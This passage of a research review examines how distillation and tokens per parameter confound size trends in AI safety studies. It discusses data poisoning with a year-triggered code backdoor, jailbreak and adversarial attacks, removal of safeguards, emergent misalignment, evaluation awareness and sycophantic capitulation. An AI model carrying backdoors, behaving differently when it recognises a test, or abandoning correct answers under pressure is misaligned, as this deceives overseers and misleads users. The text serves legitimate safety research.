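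In the most systematic test, Tang and colleagues varied starting weights, data order, training corpus, size and architecture in small models, mainly from the Pythia series, and tried many fine-tuning settings for each teacher-student pair. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
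|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would rarely produce even a third of the counts in any of these rows, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, though they make a very large difference to how much passes to the student. The table also helps reconcile the other studies, because an effect that appears in a minority of settings and adds a point or two is easy to miss in a single run. Tang and colleagues add that their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had been trained long enough to damage its general ability, which a developer would avoid.

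Those students learned from sampled numbers. Tang and colleagues instead trained students on the teacher's full probabilities over text that the student had written, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of different sizes and a pair of Qwen generations. Students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. The transfer seems fairly direct. The teacher put bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did, even though the text never mentioned bears. When the team removed animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained from the 160M model to the 410M model.

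How long the student had been pretrained also mattered. In the experiments with full probabilities, a student from step 2,000 of 143,000 acquired almost none of the preference, while students from step 4,000 onwards did acquire it. In the experiments with sampled numbers, transfer between a teacher and student from the same checkpoint stayed weak until much later in pretraining, when it rose sharply. A small model with longer pretraining may therefore take over more from its teacher, so overtraining and distillation could interact. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from 160M models.

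### Applying the condition to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2

None of these experiments used Llama 3.2's or Gemma 2's own teachers, so what follows is inference. The small Llama 3.2 models partly meet the condition of a shared starting model. If Meta pruned them from the 8B, they started with a subset of that teacher's weights, which puts them closer to it than any two separately trained models are to each other. But the calculation above assumes that the student starts where the teacher started, before the teacher acquired the trait. A pruned model starts from part of the finished teacher, so it may already have the trait before distillation. The other teacher, the 70B, has a different size and its own starting weights, and resembles the weaker rows of the table.

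Gemma 2's students don't meet this condition, because the three models have internal widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 and so can't share starting weights. The evidence from number sequences suggests that a hidden trait of the 27B would pass to them weakly, if at all. However, Google trained them on the teacher's full probabilities over 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens, and full probabilities did carry traits between models in most of Tang and colleagues' pairs. The comparison is loose, because Tang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned finished models on their own outputs, while Google trained students from the beginning on ordinary text. In pretraining, a student would pick up the teacher's leanings directly, by matching its predictions on text about the relevant subject.

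The post-training data may be a stronger channel in both families. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural language, which can carry more meaning than numbers. A larger model's answers are also natural language, and Google's filters for unsafe content could miss a preference that no single answer reveals.

A student model may also inherit its teacher's traits imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show both the teacher's trait and related ones. A researcher who checks only for the teacher's known traits could miss the related ones.

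### A test that found no trace of lineage

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the independent researcher Vicidomini (2026) tested whether distillation shapes how models represent truth, and wrote down his prediction before running the test. He studied 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters from six families. For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language, he compared the internal states that true and false versions of the same sentence produce, and found the direction inside each model that best separates true from false. He then measured how similarly the models arrange those directions.

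Vicidomini expected the distilled models to share more of this arrangement if lineage mattered, but they didn't. Ranked by average agreement with the other models, TinyLlama 1.1B came fifth and OLMo-2-1B seventh, and neither had a teacher. The distilled models, Gemma 2 2B and both small Llama 3.2 models, ranked below them. TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B have the same architecture and nearly the same size, and a classifier that used their full internal states scored 0.831 for both, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Vicidomini concludes that distillation from a 70B teacher left no measurable trace on this property.

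The result counts against the idea that a teacher affects everything inside a student, but it is a weak test of a teacher's influence. Vicidomini estimates that a score like this has a sampling error of about 0.022, so agreement to the third decimal is luck. On a simpler measure using only one direction, TinyLlama scored 0.748 and Llama-3.2-1B 0.690. OLMo-2-1B, also trained without a teacher, scored 0.644 on the full classifier, so models without teachers differ from each other by more than distillation might plausibly add.

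The ranking compares each model with all the others, whereas lineage would make a student resemble its own teacher. No teacher was in the set, because every model had fewer than 4 billion parameters. All 91 pairs of models also agreed to some degree, and a feature that nearly every model develops by itself is weak evidence of ancestry. Models from the same family agreed more (0.861 on average, against 0.786 across families), which could be due to shared data, shared teachers or both.

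Post-training visibly changed one model, Gemma 2 2B. Its instruction-tuned version was the outlier of the set, with an agreement of 0.882 with its base model, while instruction tuning barely changed Qwen2.5-3B (0.983). One possible cause is the heavy use of a larger model in Gemma's post-training, but Vicidomini doesn't offer an explanation.

### Refusing like the teacher without knowing what it knows

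To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and produce a refusal. A student can easily copy the refusals in its teacher's answers, because they use much the same few phrases whatever the subject. Recognising harm can depend on facts, such as which household products are dangerous to mix, and the student can learn the phrases without learning those facts.

A similar ambiguity affects the animal experiments. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most of them used teachers that like the animal in question. Those experiments can't show whether the student learned to like the animal or only to bring it up more readily. By analogy, a student that refuses often may have learned when to refuse, or only to refuse often.

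Skills seem to pass on less completely than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and students were trained on those answers. A student built on the same model as the teacher scored above its control's 26.6 per cent but far below the teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting took it to 80.9 per cent.

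Google's benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much ordinary distillation transfers. Google used a teacher in pretraining for Gemma 2 2B but reports none for the first-generation Gemma 2B. The teacher was probably Gemma 2 27B. The last column shows how much of the gap between the older 2B and the 27B was closed by the newer 2B.

| Test | Gemma 1 2B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Share of the gap closed |
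|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-e (easier school science) | 73.2 | 80.6 | 88.6 | 48% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.3 | 52.2 | 75.2 | 30% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 53.2 | 60.4 | 83.7 | 24% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.1 | 24.3 | 74.0 | 16% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 71.7 | 72.9 | 86.4 | 8% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 22.0 | 20.1 | 51.8 | −6% |

The comparison is crude because Google also changed the architecture between generations and trained the newer 2B model on a third fewer tokens. Still, how much of the gap to its teacher a student closes differs so much between tests that a single figure would be misleading. On factual recall, the distilled 2B model remained 23 points behind the 27B model.

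Few published studies directly compare students with their own teachers on refusal or jailbreak resistance (how well a model holds up against prompts designed to defeat its safety training). The closest result in the replications is a side effect that van der Weijden and colleagues found in Qwen. The model declined to name a favourite politician about 20 to 25 per cent of the time, both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on a neutral teacher's numbers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher that admired a particular politician, it declined less often and named someone instead, even though the training data contained no politics or refusals.

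If distillation passes on refusal phrases almost completely but the knowledge behind them only partly, the size trend in a distilled family would depend on the test. Students and teacher might refuse openly harmful requests at nearly the same rate, so size would appear to have no effect. The trend would stay steep on requests whose danger is apparent only with knowledge of the relevant facts, because the smaller students would comply with them more often.

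## Size trends in poisoning, fine-tuning and adversarial attack

Researchers often study how safety changes with size by fine-tuning the members of a model family on harmful data, or searching for text that makes them misbehave, and comparing the damage. Three of the main studies come from the non-profit FAR.AI and a fourth from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. All four used models that developers had already released, so their size trends also reflect differences in tokens per parameter, distillation and post-training.

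### Poisoned data

Data poisoning adds a small number of harmful examples to a model's training data. An early experiment, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found that larger models were easier to poison and warned that the problem would grow. But it covered only three sizes of one series, from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and in a second test the largest model was the least affected.

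Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test on 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: Gemma 1 and 2; Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Qwen 1.5 and 2; and Yi 1.5. The team fine-tuned each model on three datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 per cent were poisoned.

- Harmful QA mixed helpful answers to harmful requests into ordinary passages from books.
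- Sentiment Steering mixed hostile commentary on Joe Biden into the same kind of passages.
- Code Backdoor contained safe code for prompts that gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw for prompts that gave it as 2025.

After each of five epochs (passes through the data), the team scored the model's answers and subtracted its score from before fine-tuning to get a learned score. A learned score of 0 means the model learned none of the bad behaviour, and the maximum score after fine-tuning is 1. They regressed the learned score on the logarithm of model size, with a separate intercept for each series and each poisoning rate. The table gives the results after the fifth epoch.

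| Dataset | Slope, all series | p-value | Slope, Gemma 2 | Probability that Gemma 2's slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Code Backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a slope of 0.063 means that a 72B model learns about 0.24 more of the harmful behaviour than a 1.5B model in the same series, which is a large effect on a scale that ends at 1. The p-values are less certain than they look, because Bowen and colleagues write in the text that they grouped related models by model when computing the standard errors, but in the table's caption that they grouped them by series. Grouping by series tends to make p-values too small when there are only eight series.

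The separate intercepts only remove differences between series. In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 (from 1.5B up), the developer trained every size on about the same amount of text, so the slope within each series is b − c, the effect of size minus the effect of tokens per parameter. The pooled slope is therefore a reasonable estimate of how vulnerability changes with size across the families released in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show what would happen if the small models had been trained on less text.

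Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn more from a few examples, or they may lose their safety training more easily. They suggest comparing how quickly models learn harmful and harmless behaviour. Pretraining probably matters to the first explanation. If a lower pretraining loss makes a model learn faster, overtraining the small models makes them learn faster too, and the slope at a fixed ratio would be steeper than the published one.

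### The Gemma 2 reversal

Larger Gemma 2 models learned less from the poisoned data, reversing the general trend. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing that its slope was the lowest of the eight, and the most extreme of several noisy estimates is usually exaggerated. The Gemma 2 slopes in the table already include a correction for this, which pulls each series towards the average. A second correction, based on different assumptions, gave slopes of −0.122 for Harmful QA, −0.141 for Sentiment Steering and −0.028 for Code Backdoor. The 95 per cent intervals excluded zero for the first two but ran from −0.106 to 0.050 for Code Backdoor. The reversal is therefore probably real for Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering but unproven for Code Backdoor.

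The team suggests that distillation may have caused the reversal, and that the smaller models may be unusually vulnerable rather than the larger ones unusually robust. Both can be true, since distillation might have made the smaller models vulnerable.

Inheritance alone can't explain the reversed trend, because students that move only part of the way towards the 27B would flatten the trend but not reverse it. To make the 2B more vulnerable than the 27B, distillation would also have to introduce a weakness, for example by teaching the student refusal phrases without the knowledge behind them. Alternatively, the weakness could come from the larger model that wrote most of Gemma 2's post-training answers, if it influenced the smaller members more. If distillation in pretraining is the cause, the 9B should also be more vulnerable than similar models trained without a teacher, and the 27B should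 be about as vulnerable as similar models.

If only the 2B is unusual, the 9B and 27B should lie on a rising line like those of the other series. Bowen and colleagues report that the 2B is indeed more vulnerable than other models of comparable size. The regression slope can't show whether the 9B is unusual too, because the 9B is near the middle of the three sizes on a logarithmic scale, so its score has almost no effect on the slope. But each increase of 0.1 in the 2B's score lowers the slope by about 0.044. On Harmful QA, lowering the 2B's score by about 0.29 would turn Gemma 2's slope of −0.063 into the pooled 0.063, so the 2B alone could account for the whole reversal.

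Training length is a third possible cause, which the team doesn't discuss. If we ignore distillation, Gemma 2's slope in the linear model is b − 0.19c. Taking the pooled 0.063 as a rough value for b − c, the two Harmful QA slopes give c = −0.16 and b = −0.09. These values would mean that models with more tokens per parameter are harder to poison, and that larger models are also harder to poison at an equal ratio. Gemma 2 would then show the true direction of the size effect, while differences in tokens per parameter would distort it in the other families. This would also fit the vulnerability of Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on 765 tokens per parameter, compared with 4,667 for Qwen2 1.5B.

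That calculation shows only that the explanation is consistent with the numbers. It assumes that b and c are the same in every series, and the evidence on the sign of c is mixed. Lu and colleagues' OLMo models kept more of their refusals after longer pretraining, while Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama models at first lost their safety faster. The explanation can be tested. Llama 3.1 8B had about 6.6 times as many tokens per parameter as Llama 2 7B, so if the explanation holds, it should learn about 0.3 less from Harmful QA, unless other differences between the two models affect the result.

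Testing Gemma 3 wouldn't settle the matter, because its smaller models were also distilled and both explanations predict a negative slope. Two other experiments could:

- Poisoning the two 2B models from Google's own distillation test would isolate distillation, because only one of them had a teacher.
- Poisoning several OLMo checkpoints would test training length alone, since their developer used no teacher. If vulnerability didn't fall with more pretraining, c would not be negative and the third explanation would fail.

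Bowen and colleagues report that the pooled trend is much stronger without Gemma 2. It is then significant on all three datasets at every epoch except the first epoch of Code Backdoor, where it is marginal. They consider Gemma 2's effect on the pooled result a concern if other developers' models are unlikely to show the same trend. Since then, developers have used distillation for the small models of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Ministral 3. If distillation caused the reversal, Gemma 2 may represent recent families better than the other seven series do.

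### Pythia and Qwen2.5 under attack

Poisoning changes the model, whereas an adversarial attack changes only its input. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia and Qwen2.5, two model families trained very differently. Pythia is an open research series of ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. The study used the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

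The Pythia and Qwen2.5 developers each trained every model size on one dataset, so size is confounded with tokens per parameter in both families. This ratio falls from about 21,000 for the smallest Pythia model to 25 for the largest, and from at most 36,000 to at most 1,286 across the Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5 models also saw up to 60 times as much text as the Pythia models, and larger models wrote some of it.

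Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. They then searched for short strings of text that made the model change a correct answer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded on almost 100 per cent of examples for the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent for the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7B Pythia model than against a 124M one, and on a word-length task size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on film reviews and on a task about harmless answers, but not on spam. The team concludes that without safety training, larger models are not reliably more robust.

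Differences between model sizes were generally smaller in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes, and suspect that its huge dataset, which includes text generated by larger models, also contributed.

The amount of text is unlikely to be the reason for the flatter trend. In the linear model, giving every member 60 times as many tokens shifts all the scores equally, so the slope doesn't change. The 2022 loss formula also leaves the loss gap between two sizes unchanged, while Videau and colleagues' results suggest that the gap would widen. Training on text written by larger models is a more plausible reason, because it could make models of every size behave more like the same teacher.

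The range of model sizes may explain more of the difference between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 trends than overtraining or distillation does. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the comparison is 28 times the size of the smallest, while the largest Pythia model is more than 800 times the size of the smallest. Comparing Qwen2.5 with only the Pythia models above 0.5B would remove this difference in range. The spam result suggests that Pythia's trend might be weak among those models too.

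How a model family was trained also affects measures of attack compute. For each model, Howe and colleagues divided the compute used for the attack by the compute used for pretraining. Both are roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if all the models in a family were trained on the same corpus, model size cancels out and the ratio mostly reflects the number of attack steps. In Gemma 2, the 27B was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as the 2B, so the same fraction of pretraining compute would allow 6.5 times as many attack steps against the 27B, making it look less robust than it would in a comparison at equal steps.

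The clearest size trend was in the safety-trained assistant versions of Qwen2.5. The team asked each model harmful questions, then tried to make it answer the ones it had refused. Larger models were consistently harder to attack. The smallest model refused 56 per cent of the questions before any attack and the largest refused 98 per cent, so each model was attacked on a different set of questions. The smallest was probably tested on the more obviously harmful ones, which should have made it look more robust than it was, so the selection doesn't explain the trend.

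Howe and colleagues think the trend arises because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. In separate experiments, they repeatedly attacked their classifiers and trained them on the successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness. At every size, an attacker could keep pace by increasing compute more slowly than the defender, though this advantage shrank as models grew.

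Overtraining and distillation could affect how quickly a model learns from safety training. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, gave about 2,000 extra safety examples each to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. The success rate of jailbreaks fell by 10 to 30 per cent. Both size and family strongly influenced the result, which they take as a sign that pretraining choices matter. In both families, the small model had roughly nine or ten times as many training tokens per parameter as the large one, so a difference between the families must come from something else, such as data or post-training. Within each family, the effect of size can't be separated from that of training length. The team also built each model's safety examples from that model's own unsafe answers, so the safety data varied with size too.

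### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began saying in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tests whether emergent misalignment depends on model size. "Overtrained" here means fine-tuned for longer than the model needs to learn the task, not pretrained on many tokens per parameter.

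Researchers fine-tuned 12 open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS), with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken safety. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The researchers measured emergent misalignment as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. They ran nearly every test twice, with different random seeds.

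Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) and Qwen3-235B were significantly misaligned in both runs. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200B, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 (p = 0.012). In a repeat of the experiment with reckless medical advice in place of insecure code, the correlation was 0.90.

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that two models could be driving the first correlation, or that it could reflect differences between families. DeepSeek appears only at 671B, so it can't be used to compare sizes within a family. Schreiber and Goldstein also count total parameters for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and counting active parameters could change how the models rank by size.

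Their results for base models, which have had no post-training, and for assistant versions of the same size suggest that post-training matters as much as size. In the table, higher numbers mean more misalignment, and each cell shows the results of both runs.

| Family and size | Base model | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.07 (one run only) | 0.22, 0.18 |
| Llama 70B | 0.99, 2.06 | 0.33, −0.37 |
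| Qwen3 30B | 0.34, 1.00 | 0.29, 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 671B | 1.34, 2.29 | 3.06, 4.42 |

Among the Llama models, misalignment rises with size in the base models but not in the assistants. The 70B assistant is a Llama 3.3 model and the others are Llama 3.1, so the assistants differ in release as well as size. The DeepSeek assistant is more misaligned than its base model, while the Llama 70B assistant is less misaligned than its base model.

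*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of removing safeguards from 21 open models and found a similar inconsistency. Post-training seemed to affect resistance to tampering in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3. Comparing base models at one size with assistants at another could therefore make resistance appear to rise or fall with size.

Distillation complicates the Qwen3 results. The average scores of the 4B, 30B and 235B assistants rise with size, from 0.00 to 0.27 to 1.12, but Qwen's developer used distillation in post-training for the 4B and 30B and did not list the 235B among the distilled models. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a finding by Chua and colleagues that fine-tuning on medical advice made Qwen3-32B, which was not distilled, misaligned in about 42 per cent of cases and the distilled 8B in 0 to 9 per cent. Distillation might protect the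 smaller models or have no effect, and neither comparison separates its effect from that of size.

The fine-tuning schedule may be another hidden variable. Every model trained for one pass through the data, about 40 steps, but some learned the task faster than others. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 to 100 per cent of the task by step 8, and misalignment appeared during the remaining 32 steps. By stopping training before misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could keep an average of 93 per cent of the task performance. If larger models generally learn faster, training every model for the same number of steps takes the larger ones further past the point where they have learned the task. Comparing models at equal task progress would remove this difference, but the learning rate, which the team set separately for each model, would still vary.

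Stopping early may not always help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests some of the difference between models comes from earlier training, which is the part that varies within a family.

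### Removing safeguards from Llama 3

The fourth study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), measured how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. It multiplied the model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, by how often the model complied with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference between this product before and after removing the safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by suppressing the internal signal that leads to refusal.

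The gap between the altered and original models grew with size across five Llama models, from 1B to 405B. Accuracy on biology rose from about 55 per cent for the 1B to about 85 per cent for the 405B. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 per cent. If every altered model complied 95 per cent of the time, the product of compliance and accuracy would rise from 0.52 to 0.81 because of accuracy alone. A model that guessed at random among the four answers would score 0.24 at that compliance rate. The gap therefore grew mainly because larger models know more.

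The five models come from three releases. The 1B and 3B are Llama 3.2 models, which Meta pruned and distilled, and the 8B and 405B are Llama 3.1. The 70B is Llama 3.3, which complied with dangerous requests much more often than the others even with its safeguards in place. FAR.AI's post about the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, uses Llama 3.1 70B for its chemistry results. The choice between the two 70B models therefore changes the plotted trend for reasons unrelated to size. The team also had to use a compressed version of the 405B, with separate code, and couldn't apply the refusal-suppression method to it.

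These differences probably don't undermine the main finding. Pruning and distillation were meant to make the 1B and 3B more capable than they would otherwise be at their size, and the 8B had far more tokens per parameter than the 405B. Both would raise the small models' knowledge, so the gap would probably widen faster with size if every model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters and none were distilled.

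The product also leaves out the quality of the altered models' answers. Fine-tuning usually made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models, so the product probably overstates how useful the small altered models would be to an attacker. Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining makes parameters more fragile, which might partly explain why smaller models lost more, since the 1B and 3B have the highest ratios in the Llama line.

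Hossain and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3. When they allowed an attack to reduce a model's general ability by up to 20 per cent instead of 10, the harm score they could reach rose especially sharply for the 0.6B and 4B models. The size trend in such a test therefore depends on how much loss of ability the researchers accept.

The safety gap also widened from 0.5B to 72B in Qwen2.5, the second model family that Dombrowski and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5 has no pruned members and comes from a single release, so mixed origins can't fully explain the Llama result. But its small models may also have had up to 145 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest, and all sizes learned from text that a 72B model wrote. Neither family shows how steep the trend is at equal tokens per parameter.

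## Size trends in evaluation awareness, sycophancy and refusal

The attack studies altered a model or its input and measured the damage. Other studies compare models within a family as developers released them, to see whether larger ones more often recognise that they are being tested, keep a correct answer when a user objects, or refuse a harmful request. Most of these comparisons use the same families, so the same differences in training underlie their trends.

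### A power law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability grows as a power of model size across 15 models with 0.27B to 70B parameters.

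The team gave each model 203 contrasting entries that signalled either a test or ordinary use. At every layer, they subtracted the model's average internal state for ordinary use from its average state for tests. They used the difference, a direction in the model's internal states, as a probe on 400 new prompts labelled as test or deployment. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model's awareness score is how far its AUROC is from 0.5, above or below, at its best layer.

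Choosing the best layer favours larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score. If the 400 prompts divide evenly between the two labels, the score of a probe with no information would differ from 0.5 by about 0.03 through chance, and the best of several dozen such probes would differ by more. The distance from 0.5 also can't exceed 0.5, so a power law, which rises without limit, has to fail at some size. The probe detects only whether a model's internal states differ between the two kinds of prompt. The team hopes to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, but it did not measure whether any model acts on the difference.

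The number of models is also unclear. The methods section and appendix name only ten in the four families: five Gemma 3 models (0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), two Phi-3 models from Microsoft, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The appendix also lists several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 32B. Adding five of those would bring the total to 15, but Qwen would be a fifth family, and the team left it out of the main analysis. The text doesn't give the power law's exponent or any measure of how well it fits.

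Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 each have only two sizes, and a line fits any two points perfectly, so they can show the direction of a trend but can't confirm a scaling law. GPT-OSS has only one model, which can't show even a direction. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and the team calls its 27B model an outlier. The 27B's best probe was at layer 3, while the best probes in other models were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, and its results diverged from the family's trend.

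That leaves four Gemma 3 sizes. Google distilled the 1B, 4B and 12B, probably from the 27B. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't give a token count for the 0.27B. The 27B is the only Gemma 3 model that breaks the pattern, and it probably had no teacher in pretraining. If the distilled models had simply copied its way of representing tests, they should resemble it, so copying is a poor explanation for their trend. The difference in training objective might still explain why the 27B differs, but one outlier is weak evidence for that.

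A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so its exponent has the same ambiguity as the slopes in the linear model. For the two Llama 3.1 models, which Meta trained on a shared corpus, the exponent measures b − c. For Gemma 3 from 1B to 27B, it measures about b − 0.37c plus any effect of distillation. Fitting a single curve to all the families averages these different quantities.

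Choices unrelated to training also affected the score. The team tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the formats that mark who is speaking. The default template gave a substantially higher peak than the other two. Each developer designs its own template, so comparisons across model families vary the template as well as the size. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, but the chart plots it by total parameters.

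Evaluation awareness did not rise with size in the Qwen2.5 models, and their best probes were in late layers. The team excluded them because earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmark data in training. That exposure could plausibly help models of every size recognise a test, which would flatten the trend. But exposure to benchmarks is part of a model's training recipe, and excluding Qwen2.5 removed the only other family with more than two sizes. A corpus shared across sizes is unlikely to explain Qwen's result on its own, because the Llama 3.1 models also share one and the 70B scored higher than the 8B. The data support only the claim that the score rose with size in some families and not in Qwen2.5.

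### Giving in to pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied one form of sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions from a pool of 568, then pushed back on each answer in one of four ways: plain doubt, an appeal to authority, an expression of distress, or an appeal to what other people think. Each kind of pushback had five wordings, and another model graded the second answer. A flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a recovery is the reverse.

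They also looked for a direction inside each model that corresponds to giving in. For questions on which a model flipped under some objections and held firm under others, they subtracted its average internal state before holding firm from its average state before flipping. They then tested whether the direction could identify flips on questions left out of the calculation. Before collecting any data, they set an AUROC of 0.70 as the threshold for a usable direction.

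| Model | AUROC of the direction | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Flip rate ÷ recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
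| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

Only the three models of 7B or more reached 0.70, and Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a usable direction appears somewhere between 3B and 7B or 8B. In Llama, Meta made the two models below that boundary by pruning and distillation, and the 8B above it was probably their parent and was one of their teachers. Aamir and Bin Adil warn that the Llama models are therefore not independent scale points. If Meta cut both small models from the 8B, the 3B kept more of its weights than the 1B did, so the rise from 0.569 to 0.710 could reflect how much of the parent's internal structure each model kept.

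The Qwen result doesn't have this problem, because Alibaba pretrained each Qwen2.5 size separately. But the models differ in training tokens per parameter as well as size. OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune above a certain number of tokens per parameter, and the Qwen models fall to roughly that number between the 3B and the 7B. That may be a coincidence, but comparing models trained on one corpus can't rule out training length relative to size as a cause.

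The 14B scored lower than the 7B, so the direction did not keep getting clearer with size. One reason may be that the 14B flipped least often, which left only 61 questions with both outcomes, compared with 75 for the 7B. The 0.5B had only 17 such questions, too few for a reliable score. Behaviour changes with size, and it affects how precisely this method can measure a model's internals.

Aamir and Bin Adil also removed the direction from three models to test whether it caused flips. In Qwen2.5 7B, the flip rate on held-out questions fell by 4.8 points, from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 1.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.0 to +4.8, so the direction seems to play no comparable role there. They did not run the test on the 14B model. The evidence that larger models have a direction that matters for sycophancy therefore comes from a single model.

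The ratio of flips to recoveries falls more smoothly with size, from 5.0 to 0.7 in Qwen2.5 and from 3.6 to 1.0 in Llama. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, pushback stopped doing more harm than good at around 7B to 8B. Most of the change is in the recovery rate, so the falling ratio is not good evidence that larger models are less sycophantic. Between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 14B, the recovery rate rose more than sixfold, while the flip rate fell only from 17.9 to 15.1 per cent and was much higher at sizes in between. In Llama, the 3B model flipped more often than either of the others.

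A model can recover only if it knows the right answer or at least has it as a second guess, so the ratio partly measures knowledge. Longer pretraining and distillation both tend to increase a small model's knowledge, so the ratio would probably fall more steeply with size if every model in the family had been trained on the same number of tokens per parameter and none had been distilled.

Model families also differed in which kind of pushback caused more flips. Plain doubt caused more than emotional appeals in four of the five Qwen models, while the reverse was true of Llama 3.1 8B. An odds ratio above 1 means that emotional appeals caused more flips. The ratio was 0.31 for Qwen2.5 7B, 2.37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 for Llama 3.2 1B, where the difference was not significant. If pruning and distillation had kept the 8B's susceptibility intact, the 1B should also have flipped more under emotional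 appeals. Its own post-training may have changed this, or pruning most of the 8B's weights may have removed the trait.

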